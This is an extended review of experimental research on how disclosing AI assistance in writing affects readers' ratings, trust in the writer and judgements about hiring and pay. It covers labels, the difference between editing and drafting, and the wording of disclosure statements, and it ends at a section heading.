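Zhang and Gosline (2023; summarised by MIT Sloan) found that people rated texts higher when they knew a human had written them, but not lower when they knew AI had. They call this pattern "human favoritism". The texts were short advertisements for products such as an air fryer and messages for campaigns such as eating less junk food. Ten professionals from a leading consulting firm wrote some of them and GPT-4 wrote others. For the rest, either a professional or GPT-4 wrote the final version from the other's draft. The researchers then asked 1,203 people to rate the texts, either without knowing how each one was produced or with a label that truthfully told them.

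Readers who knew that a professional had written a text alone were slightly more satisfied with it, by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and said they would pay about 20% more for it. For texts that involved GPT-4, knowing the source made no reliable difference.

Readers may have given the bonus partly for expertise, because the label identified the humans as experts from a top firm. Zhang and Gosline argue against this because a third set of readers, who knew that such experts had written some of the texts, did not give higher ratings. But those readers did not know which texts the experts had written, so they had no reason to give any particular one extra credit. With only about 100 readers for each combination of text type and information, the experiment could also have missed a small deduction for AI.

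Wang and colleagues did find a deduction, since they compared an AI label with no label. The two results may differ because of what readers assume about unlabelled text. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, readers of an unlabelled, professional-quality message did not suspect AI. If readers already assume a person wrote the text, a human label adds no information, and the whole penalty will look like a deduction for AI. Once readers start to suspect AI everywhere, unlabelled texts will score lower, and the same penalty will look more like a bonus for humans. The split between deduction and bonus could therefore shift over the years without any change in how people feel about AI.

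The effect of disclosure on a writer depends on whether readers reward human authorship or mark down AI use. If they only reward human authorship, they rate a writer who discloses AI use no lower than one who says nothing, but still lower than one whose work is labelled "written by a human". If they mark down AI use, a writer who used AI gets a better rating by not disclosing it.

### Ratings and what people will pay

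Readers give up no money or effort when they give a story a lower score, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether the penalty persists when both are at stake. In December 2024, they asked 654 Americans to read a story about a professor who struggles with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were led to think that Brown wrote the story, and the other half learned that ChatGPT did.

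The researchers stopped the story halfway through and asked each person how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They then drew an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much owed the drawn amount, rather than their own offer, and got to read on. Under this method, people do best by stating what the ending is worth to them.

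The AI label lowered an overall index of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations, with some of the largest falls in authenticity and literary merit. But people offered about 18 cents for the ending under either label, with a difference of 0.2 cents. The time they were willing to work differed by 0.04 minutes, and they spent about as long reading under both labels. Among the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but offered about as much.

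This doesn't quite show that the penalty disappears when money is at stake. In the same data, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations should therefore lower offers by only about 1.3 cents, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Participants were also partway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it, a reason to pay that someone choosing a book in a shop doesn't have. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their results may not apply to the decision to start reading.

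Raj, Berg and Seamans found no reliable effect on payment either when, in one of their experiments on humanising the AI, they asked 864 people whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece. This adds little, because the plain AI label did not reliably lower the text's appeal in that experiment. The 20% bonus in Zhang and Gosline's experiment was imaginary money, since readers were asked to picture themselves as a seller with a budget of $1,000. So far, labels have changed how people rate a text more clearly than what they will give up for it, but for a student or a job applicant the rating is itself the outcome.

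### What readers prefer without a label

In poetry, the penalty falls on writing that readers like when they don't know who wrote it. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, compared poems by famous writers with ChatGPT imitations. According to Nature Asia, 1,634 people each read five real poems and five imitations and guessed which were which. They were more likely to think that a person had written the AI poems than the real ones. In a separate experiment, readers gave the AI poems higher ratings for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. But readers who learned that AI had written a poem thought less of it, according to eWeek.

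Popularity with general readers is a limited measure of quality. Porter and Machery suggest that inexperienced poetry readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler, and mistook the complexity of the human poems for AI nonsense. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes that the AI poems were any good. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

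Expert readers were less favourable to AI writing until researchers trained a model specifically for the task. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had completed or were taking a master's in creative writing. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Writers and models alike received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. The writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing the source, and never judged their own.

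The expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After this, the expert judges preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. The 131 general readers preferred the AI passages before and after the fine-tuning.

The comparison wasn't quite even. The fine-tuned model had trained on hundreds of times more of each author's text than the excerpts contained, although the human writers may have known some of the books. The writers were also imitating someone else, and might have done better in their own voices. The result shows that AI can produce short literary passages that trained readers prefer, but not that it can do the same with a whole novel.

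*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger analysis that adds 516 general readers. It estimates that a general reader would choose the fine-tuned passage for its writing quality 70% of the time, compared with 58% for an expert. But general readers barely agreed with one another about individual passages, so the 70% averages very different tastes.

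Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the passages through an AI detector, which flagged 97% of those from ordinary prompting but only 3% from the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, the experts were less likely to choose a passage the more strongly the detector identified it as AI. Clichés explained part of this. Some experts may also have recognised the AI style and marked the passage down because they thought AI had written it. A blind evaluation can therefore still contain some of the disclosure penalty, since readers can suspect AI without a label.

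A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers about having preferred AI passages. Many said they had lost confidence in their taste. Some began to define good writing less by its aesthetic quality and more by the process and intention behind it. By that definition, judging a text includes considering how it was made, so a reader who rates it lower after seeing an AI label is being consistent.

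High blind ratings can make up for the penalty. In Zhang and Gosline's experiment, readers who knew the source of every text still rated those whose final version GPT-4 wrote at least as highly as the professionals' work. A writer who discloses AI use may therefore be marked down for the label and still score higher than one who worked alone.

### Whether the penalty is fading

The experiments up to the end of 2024 show no sign that the penalty was shrinking. The AI label lowered ratings of the poems by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations in March 2023. It lowered the appeal of the stories by 0.20 to 0.32 in the last three of the sixteen experiments, and Abel and Johnson found a reduction of 0.28 in December 2024. These comparisons are rough because the texts, labels and rating scales all changed.

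A 2026 story experiment by Todasco and Cesare found no reliable difference in ratings between a human label and a Claude label. This is weak evidence that the penalty is declining, since an experiment with 257 readers would miss a penalty of 0.25 standard deviations about half the time. Michigan Ross calls it an open question whether the penalty will last, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

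Studies have not consistently shown that familiarity with AI reduces the penalty. In their preprint, Raj and colleagues saw a hint that people who knew AI tools well penalised first-person poems less, but there was no consistent pattern across the sixteen experiments. Abel and Johnson found no difference by familiarity. The British news experiment gives the idea more support, but only for perceived accuracy. A proper test would repeat one experiment every year with the same texts and labels and a new sample of readers.

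The age of the models matters more for the blind comparisons than for the label effect. Chakrabarty and Dhillon published their results in 2026, but the models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all date from 2024. Their finding that experts strongly prefer human writers to a model with an ordinary prompt may not hold for the models of late 2026. The label effect is less tied to any one model because it depends on what readers believe about AI. The prize-winning stories drew a penalty even though they contained no AI text.

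## How much AI help a writer admits to

The statement "AI was used" is true whether a chatbot corrected the writer's grammar, translated a draft, commented on the argument, wrote the first version or wrote the entire text.

Suppose an economist dictates an argument in Portuguese and has an AI model translate it into English. The whole argument is hers, but the AI chose every English word. Her article could be called "AI-generated" because of its wording or "AI-assisted" because of its content, but the first term suggests that she contributed little, and the second suggests that she wrote the English herself.

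Writers, like readers, can be unsure how much AI contributed to a text. According to the Online Learning Consortium, many authors don't realise that writing tools such as Grammarly and Quillbot use language models, so a writer could honestly sign a statement that no AI was used and be wrong. PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* reports that in 2023 a large British media company hired reporters who work with AI and said so in their bylines, but a byline has little room to explain what the AI did. The University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes an experiment in which people read a story about the sweetener aspartame under one of five bylines, such as "written by staff writer with artificial intelligence tool". AI involvement lowered trust even among readers who did not understand its extent.

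### Editing and drafting

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, tested whether raters treat editing and drafting differently. They first collected 407 texts of 200 to 250 words from American crowd workers. About half were argumentative essays on topics such as a higher tax on junk food, and the rest were short stories. Some workers wrote alone. Others wrote their own text and had ChatGPT polish it, under a hidden instruction not to add content. Still others had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions.

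Another 786 people each rated six texts from one to five stars. Of these raters, 406 were told how the writer had worked and 380 were not. If ChatGPT had generated the draft, the 406 were told so, and also that the writer had prompted it to make improvements.

Disclosing AI drafting lowered the average rating of both essays and stories. Disclosing AI editing lowered the ratings of stories but had no reliable effect on essays. Learning that a writer had worked alone made no reliable difference, so there was no sign of the bonus for human authorship that Zhang and Gosline found.

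The penalty varied with raters' confidence in their own writing and their familiarity with ChatGPT. Confident writers took 0.32 stars off AI-drafted essays, and less confident writers took off 0.23. For stories, confident writers took off 0.26 stars for AI drafting and 0.18 for AI editing, while less confident writers showed no reliable penalty. The penalty for drafting came mainly from people who knew ChatGPT less well, and those who knew it better were mainly responsible for the penalty on edited stories.

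A writer who admitted to AI drafting could still be better off, because AI-drafted texts scored higher than texts people wrote alone. This doesn't prove that AI improved the writing, since the writers chose how to work after seeing what each option paid.

### What disagreement means for one writer

Li and colleagues also found that disclosure made raters disagree more about the same text when it was an AI-drafted essay or an AI-edited story.

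Suppose disclosure lowers an essay's average rating from 3.5 stars to 3.2 and raises the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.0. If the ratings are normally distributed, the chance that a random rater gives the essay less than 2.5 stars rises from 11% to 24%. The lower average alone would raise it to 19%, and the extra disagreement among raters adds the other 5 points.

More disagreement among raters can also help a writer. In the same example, the chance of a rating above 4.5 stars falls only from 11% to 10%, whereas the lower average alone would have cut it to 5%. So disagreement hurts a student who needs to clear a low pass mark but may help a novelist who needs one enthusiastic editor. For both, the result depends more on who reads the work. Averaging four independent ratings would halve the standard deviation but would not restore the 0.3 stars lost on average.

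Disclosure changed the ranking of the essays much more than you might expect from these small falls. The table shows how the writers of the top-rated 10% of essays worked.

| How the essay was written | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 12.1% | 30.1% |
| With AI editing | 24.3% | 45.4% |
| With AI drafting | 63.6% | 24.5% |

The top tenth was only about 20 essays, so the exact shares are uncertain. But in a contest with few prizes, disclosure would have moved many of the prizes from writers who had AI draft their essays to writers who used it for editing or not at all. The ranking of stories hardly changed, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because AI drafting had given the best stories less of an advantage than the best essays. They used GPT-3.5, and a current model might give a larger advantage.

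The economist's use of AI falls between editing and drafting. The AI reworded her own content, but it also wrote every sentence. If a disclosure form offered only those two options, her choice could decide whether readers rated her work lower.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Headline experiments at the University of Zurich show that the effect of an AI label depends heavily on how much of the work readers guess the AI did. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) first showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half true and half false. Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points and a "false" label by 9.33, so readers did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

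In the second experiment, about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain used a six-point scale to rate the accuracy of 10 headlines and their own willingness to share them. One group saw no labels. Four other groups saw the AI-generated headlines labelled as such, and three of these also read a definition of the label.

| What readers learned about the label | Change compared with no label |
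|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No reliable change |
| A journalist wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No reliable change |

People who read no definition reacted almost exactly like those who learned that AI had done everything, so they seem to have assumed full automation. The penalty disappeared when readers learned that a journalist had done part of the work.

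Altay and Gilardi also asked people who had read no definition what "AI-generated" meant to them. They agreed most strongly that it meant AI had written the whole article (an average of 5.11 on a seven-point scale). They agreed slightly less that it covered smaller uses, such as writing a first draft. On average, they disagreed that it meant AI had chosen the topic. Readers probably take "full automation" to mean that AI wrote all of the text, not that it made every editorial decision.

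A short explanation on a real website may work less well than in the experiment, where people had to answer a question about the definition and then saw it again before they rated any headlines. The penalty was also small to begin with. Even so, if a journal labelled the economist's article "AI-generated", many readers would probably assume that AI had written it from scratch.

### When disclosure seems necessary

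Readers and writers also disagree about how much help needs disclosing. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee asked 727 Americans in August 2025 to imagine being either the reader or the writer of a text, such as a cover letter, a software tutorial or a science fiction story. None of the imagined situations had a rule against using AI. Each person then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

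The vignettes varied how the writer had used AI. The table shows how these differences affected readers' odds of calling disclosure necessary. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. Each row compares the situation described with its opposite.

| How the writer used AI | Readers' odds of saying yes |
|---|---|
| Could not have produced a similar text without it (low replaceability) | 2.1 times as high |
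| Had no clear plan and let it lead (low intentionality) | 3.5 times as high |
| Used much of its output with few or no changes (high directness) | 2.6 times as high |
| Put in little time and effort | No reliable change |

It also made no reliable difference whether the text was for evaluation, learning or entertainment.

When the writer let the AI lead, writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than readers'. If 80% of readers called it necessary, for example, about 45% of writers would. When the writer steered the AI towards a clear plan, with everything else the same, the regression estimate of the gap was close to zero, because steering made readers less likely to want disclosure but did not have that effect on writers.

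Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may take too much credit for work they produced with AI. Their participants only imagined a situation, so they had nothing to lose by saying they would disclose AI help. A real applicant who expects disclosure to lower their rating may see even less need to disclose.

The economist's case is mixed on the three features that mattered. She knew exactly what she wanted to argue, which makes disclosure seem less necessary. But it seems more necessary because she used the AI's wording directly and may have been unable to write the English herself.

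### Why findings on partial help conflict

Some experiments find little penalty for limited AI help. AI editing had no reliable effect on essay ratings, and clearly defining the label removed the penalty for headlines. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) describes an experiment with human-written news, travel writing, health information and jokes. People judged the content similarly whether they thought it came from a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI, although they were less satisfied when they thought AI was involved. Yet Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers penalised stories by a human using AI as heavily as stories by AI alone, and Sahebi and colleagues found a penalty for AI-assisted messages.

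Genre may be part of the explanation. Li and colleagues used the same method for stories and essays and found an editing penalty only for stories. But finding a reliable effect for stories and not for essays doesn't establish that the effects differ, especially with only 58 edited stories and 49 edited essays.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested a wider range of genres. Their 261 Japanese participants rated a text's author, learned that between 0% and 100% of the text "was generated or edited by AI", and then rated the author again. Ratings fell further as the stated share rose. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness and likability fell especially far for personal messages, such as letters of thanks or encouragement. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter that was supposedly only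 10% AI. Fiction and poetry did no worse than factual descriptions, which gives little support to the idea that creative writing as a whole attracts a larger penalty. However, participants rated the author rather than the text, and asking them twice may have encouraged them to change their answers.

Missing detail better explains why disclosing partial AI help can lower ratings as much as disclosing full generation. If Raj, Berg and Seamans' readers filled in that detail as people did with headlines, many of them pictured AI writing the whole story, whether the label named a human using AI or AI alone. They did see some difference between the labels, because they credited a human using AI with more emotional ability than AI alone. Li's raters still marked down stories they knew AI had only edited, so detail may reduce the penalty for creative writing without removing it.

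Small changes in a label's wording seem to matter less than what the reader learns about the AI's role. Altay and Gilardi changed their label from "Article generated by Artificial Intelligence" to "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" between experiments and found effects of similar size.

The size of the penalty also depends on what AI-assisted work is compared with. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* found no reliable difference between ratings of creative work by a person working with AI and work by two people. Raj, Berg and Seamans compared a human using AI with a human working alone, so part of the penalty they found may be for having help of any kind. A good test would show people the same story with different labels, saying that the writer used AI, that AI corrected the grammar, that AI wrote the first draft,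 or that a human editor corrected the grammar.

A more detailed disclosure can also lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared one-line and detailed disclosure statements on news articles. For lifestyle articles, trust averaged 9.9 out of 15 without a statement, 10.2 with one line and 9.2 with the detailed version. For political articles, trust hardly changed. The analysis included only 34 people, all of whom read the articles without statements first.

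The detailed version also disclosed more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the longer statement listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to these additional uses rather than to the level of detail. The explanation in the headline experiment showed readers that AI had done less than they assumed, whereas the longer statement here may have suggested that it had done more.

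### What a disclosure statement should specify

Readers need to know which tasks the AI performed and whether it supplied ideas and facts or only wording, which a percentage doesn't show. Under Nakano and colleagues' description, "generated or edited by AI", the economist's article would count as 100% AI, as would one that a chatbot invented from a single prompt. The vignettes suggest that a statement should also cover who decided on the content and how much of the AI's wording remains in the final version.

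A disclosure should state the facts of the AI's help and let the reader judge them. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), people asked how to credit AI for its part in shared work considered, among other things, the quality of the contribution and their personal values. So a writer who calls the help "minor" may be applying a different standard from the reader's.

Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* reproduces a good example from KXAN, an American television station. It explains that journalists gathered all the facts, AI helped convert the article into its current format, and staff edited and approved the result. The economist could be just as brief:

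"An AI model translated this article from my dictation in Portuguese. The argument and evidence are mine. I checked the English against the recording."

If a writer's English is too weak to check the translation of her work, she should say who checked it, or that nobody did. Otherwise readers could mistake a translation error for an error in her reasoning.

The order of the sentences also matters. Six of Prajod and colleagues' original 40 participants missed or skipped at least one disclosure statement, even though the researchers had asked everyone to read them. Many participants suggested a short notice with a link to further detail. A writer who expects readers to stop after one sentence should use that sentence to say what the AI did, as the economist does by starting with the translation.

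## How disclosure changes the judgement of the writer

Across three experiments and a field survey with several waves, McGuire found that participants judged creators who had worked with AI more harshly than those who had worked with another person. McGuire found no reliable penalty for the creative work itself. In one of the experiments, participants also assumed that creators who had worked with AI had put in less effort.

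A low opinion of the writer carries over to the next piece of work, while a low rating may affect only one text. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. They note that when trust falls, people share less information, spend more on monitoring, discount each other's guidance and hesitate to collaborate. A doctoral student may have the same supervisor for years, and a reporter the same editor, so lost trust could harm either of them more than a lower mark on one text.

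### Thirteen experiments on trust

The main evidence on trust comes from Schilke and Reimann (2025), who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In each one, people judged someone who either disclosed using AI or did not. Those they judged included professors, supervisors, subordinates, analysts, designers and investment funds. The work ranged from routine emails and application letters to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. Disclosure lowered trust in all 13 experiments. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives three of the results:

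| Who judged | What they learned | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A professor used AI for grading | 16% |
| Investors | A firm used AI in its advertisements | 18% |
| Clients | A graphic designer used AI | 20% |

As percentages of a rating scale, these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

In one experiment from their 2026 article, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a notice in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half of the participants saw that the director had drafted the notice with ChatGPT. The others saw a loading wheel and no mention of AI. Everyone then answered questions about the director, such as whether they would feel comfortable giving him a critical task without being able to monitor him.

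Average trust was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15%, or 0.46 standard deviations. This is larger than the penalties of 0.20 to 0.32 that Raj, Berg and Seamans found for stories. But the study had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.87, so the two effects may not differ.

A dismissal notice may also be an unusually bad place to use AI. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which people judged AI users most harshly when the task was social, and criticised them far less for using AI to write code or organise a schedule.

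### Perceived legitimacy

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust beyond any effect of algorithm aversion. They propose that disclosure does this by making a person's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for the setting. For example, people expect a manager to weigh up job applicants herself. If she says she used ChatGPT, she seems to have broken with the normal way of doing the job, and colleagues become less sure what else to expect from her. Three of the 13 experiments tested this explanation, and all three supported it.

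Legitimacy is so broad that the explanation could mean only that people distrust conduct they think is wrong. Schilke and Reimann (2026) therefore divide legitimacy into three narrower beliefs: that the person works in a typical way, is committed to the job, and is authentic.

They began by asking 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six respondents had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate and explained them in writing. Their explanations matched the three beliefs, but the questions made that likely. One question defined a kind of legitimacy partly as being "seen as common practice", and several people replied that using ChatGPT was not common practice.

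The warehouse experiment is a better test. Disclosure made the director seem less typical, less committed and less authentic, and these ratings statistically accounted for the fall in trust. Schilke and Reimann think that people first notice something unusual and only then question the person's commitment and authenticity. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish this order, since the beliefs are only correlated with each other.

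If disclosure lowers trust because it strikes people as unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary at work, even among people who still have reservations about AI. Researchers can test this prediction. The penalty could persist however common AI becomes if people mainly object to the writer putting in less effort.

### Wording, rules and exposure

Schilke and Reimann tried several ways of softening the disclosure, but according to Ober, trust still fell when the statement said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the AI's output. In Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment, by contrast, the penalty disappeared once readers learned that AI had only improved a journalist's style. Those readers were judging whether a headline was accurate, which a little polishing gives no reason to doubt, whereas people judging a person may take even minor help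 as a sign of carelessness.

The basic result was also the same whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so people apparently don't excuse a writer because a rule required the statement. The effect also didn't depend on whether people already knew that AI was involved. This is more surprising, since a statement that tells people nothing new should not change their opinion. Schilke and Reimann suggest that disclosure draws attention to a practice that people would otherwise have let pass, and so prompts them to judge it.

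The fall in trust was smaller, but did not disappear, among people with a favourable view of technology and among those who thought AI was accurate. Familiarity with AI and frequent use of it did not reduce the penalty, according to Schilke and Reimann's EGADE article, *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* They call this a kind of hypocrisy, because people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves.

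Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running an AI detector, than when the user admitted to it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, University of Arizona, 2025) concludes that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". But the comparison covers only people whose AI use became known, and writers who stayed silent and escaped detection kept the most trust.

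### Laziness, competence and hiring

People can withhold trust because they doubt someone's honesty, ability or effort. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examined judgements of ability and effort in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

Reif and colleagues first asked 497 people to imagine doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or a dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

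Their fears were justified. In Reif and colleagues' next experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the employees who had help from AI as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups, so the penalty is not simply for needing help. The 384 descriptions varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, and the penalty appeared regardless of these differences.

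One explanation is that AI makes it harder to tell who deserves the credit. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) argue in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* that because AI reduces the ability and effort a task requires, observers infer that the person who used it has less of both. Reif told Dolan that she found this ironic, since the person may have used AI to get more done.

The third experiment tested whether such impressions affect decisions. 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never used it. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had performed, so they had a reason to put any dislike of AI aside.

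Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the candidate who did not use it either, while those who used it more often were more likely to choose the daily user. Both groups were hiring for the same task and would have earned more by choosing the better performer, so at least one group was wrong about which kind of candidate to prefer.

The penalty disappeared in part of the fourth experiment. Here 1,006 people evaluated candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI, and others used conventional tools such as Microsoft Office. Evaluators who did not use AI themselves tended to see the candidates who did as lazy and therefore as a worse fit for the job, especially for manual tasks. For digital tasks, which clearly suited AI, the candidates who used it seemed a slightly better fit than the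 others.

Frequent AI users were also less likely to think other users were lazy. This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that frequent use made no difference to trust. But the two teams measured different judgements, and someone could think a colleague hardworking and still hesitate to rely on work the colleague did with AI. Neither set of experiments tested this directly.

### A strong reputation and a denial

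If people distrust AI users because they know nothing else about them, a good reputation should reduce that distrust. Carnevale, Benegal and Vincent tested this in two experiments on creative professionals, published in *Academy of Management Discoveries*. Carnevale (2026) describes the experiments in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*.

Participants in the first experiment all listened to the same short piece of music from a supposed video game soundtrack. The researchers told some that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it and others that a first-year music student had. They also told some people in each group that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

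The AI disclosure damaged the reputations of both Zimmer and the student and lowered ratings of creative competence, according to Florida International University's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026). Zimmer's fame still helped him in one way, because participants assumed that he had relied less on AI than the student had. This suggests that people fill in the missing details of a vague disclosure partly from what they know about the person.

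Zimmer's established reputation did not prevent the penalty, but he started with such a high standing that he may still have been well ahead of the student after losing a good deal of it. Zimmer has also said that he would not use AI to compose, so participants who knew this may have doubted the description.

The second experiment concerned an advertising employee with a strong record of creative work. In different versions, the employee admitted using AI for creative work, admitted using it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, rejected AI because creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences, or did not mention it. Admitting to creative use harmed the employee's reputation and made participants less keen to collaborate with them. Limiting AI to administrative tasks reduced the harm slightly but did not remove it, even though such tasks do not affect the originality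 of the advertising. Carnevale and colleagues attribute the penalty mainly to doubts about authenticity.

Participants rated the employee who denied using AI no higher than the one who said nothing. They may have assumed that the silent employee had not used AI and so learned nothing new from the denial, or they may not have believed the denial.

### Judgements with money at stake

A limitation of most of these experiments is that participants read about a stranger, gave an opinion that had no consequences for them and never dealt with the person again. People might be more careful, or more forgiving, if their opinion affected them.

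*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) tested whether people would pay to punish AI users. Workers counted emojis in five picture grids and could earn a £1 bonus. Some could press a button to see a correct answer from Google's Gemini. The participants, 491 British adults, then received 40p each, which they could keep or spend on destroying part of a worker's bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p, and they gained nothing by it. Each participant made 13 such decisions, and one, chosen at random, counted.

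The table shows the average share of the bonus that participants destroyed. In one condition they saw how often the worker had really used the AI, and in the other they saw only what the worker reported.

| Grids solved with AI | Actual use | Self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI. Workers who relied fully on AI therefore lost about 26p more than those who worked without it, and participants disapproved strongly enough to spend their own money on punishing them.

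The top row suggests that some people disbelieve a denial. Participants destroyed slightly more when a worker claimed not to have used AI than when they could see that this was true. The gap is under two percentage points, and workers who denied using AI did not fare reliably worse than those who had no access to it. But participants punished heavy users slightly less for admitted use than for observed use. Workers in the self-report condition had to make a statement, so they could not stay silent as Carnevale's advertising employee could.

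Pressing a button for the answer and collecting the full bonus is closer to cheating in a game than to having AI improve a report, so these amounts may not apply to writing. In *The AI Penalty*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) studied pay for a wider range of work. In 13 studies with 4,956 participants, people consistently paid AI users less than those who worked without AI, both in imagined situations and with real payments to gig workers. Beliefs about how much effort the worker had made, and how much of the core idea or creative contribution had come from the worker, explained the difference.

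In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) studied what workers do when they expect such a penalty. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online job platform, to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator from human resources would help decide who received a better-paid second job. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's.

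Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their AI use was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They gave up correct answers to look less dependent on AI, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task. When Almog asked which quality they wanted their public feedback to mention, workers whose AI use would appear in that feedback were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement.

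Almog then rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another. Each rater's pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with, and a higher rating made a pairing more likely, so raters had no financial reason to penalise AI use in itself. Yet following three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. This is strong evidence against the objection that the penalty appears only when raters have nothing at stake, although the task did not involve writing.

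### Experienced evaluators and people who know each other

Almog's raters had done the job themselves, so unfamiliarity with the work cannot explain their ratings. Schilke and Reimann's participants included legal analysts and hiring managers, who also trusted AI users less. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review the same code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, even though they could inspect the code themselves.

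The part of the objection about strangers is harder to answer. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for an employee with a long-standing reputation for hard work. Schilke and Reimann likewise limit their conclusions to first encounters with largely unknown people. Zimmer's case only partly answers the objection, because participants knew of his fame but had never worked with him.

Almog told one group of workers that their evaluator had been assured of their strong record on Upwork, which an employer would normally learn by working with them. These workers avoided AI recommendations as much as those who weren't given that reassurance. However, this shows what the workers feared, and an evaluator who really knew them might have been more lenient.

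A long relationship could make a disclosure matter less or more. Suppose a manager's opinion of a writer is the average of her ratings for ten reports, and a disclosure takes 0.5 points off one of them. Her opinion falls by only 0.05 points. But if she starts to wonder whether AI also wrote the other nine, her opinion could fall by the full 0.5. She can also ask the writer to explain the reasoning in a report, which participants in these experiments could not do.

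McGuire's field survey suggests that the penalty exists outside experiments, but a survey cannot randomly assign who uses AI. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026), a study of coworkers, points out that AI use reveals less about a person as it becomes standard practice. Its results suggest that coworkers also respond to what someone produces with AI, and that their response depends on how closely their own tasks are connected to that person's work.

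## When a lower rating is a bias and when it is a reasonable inference

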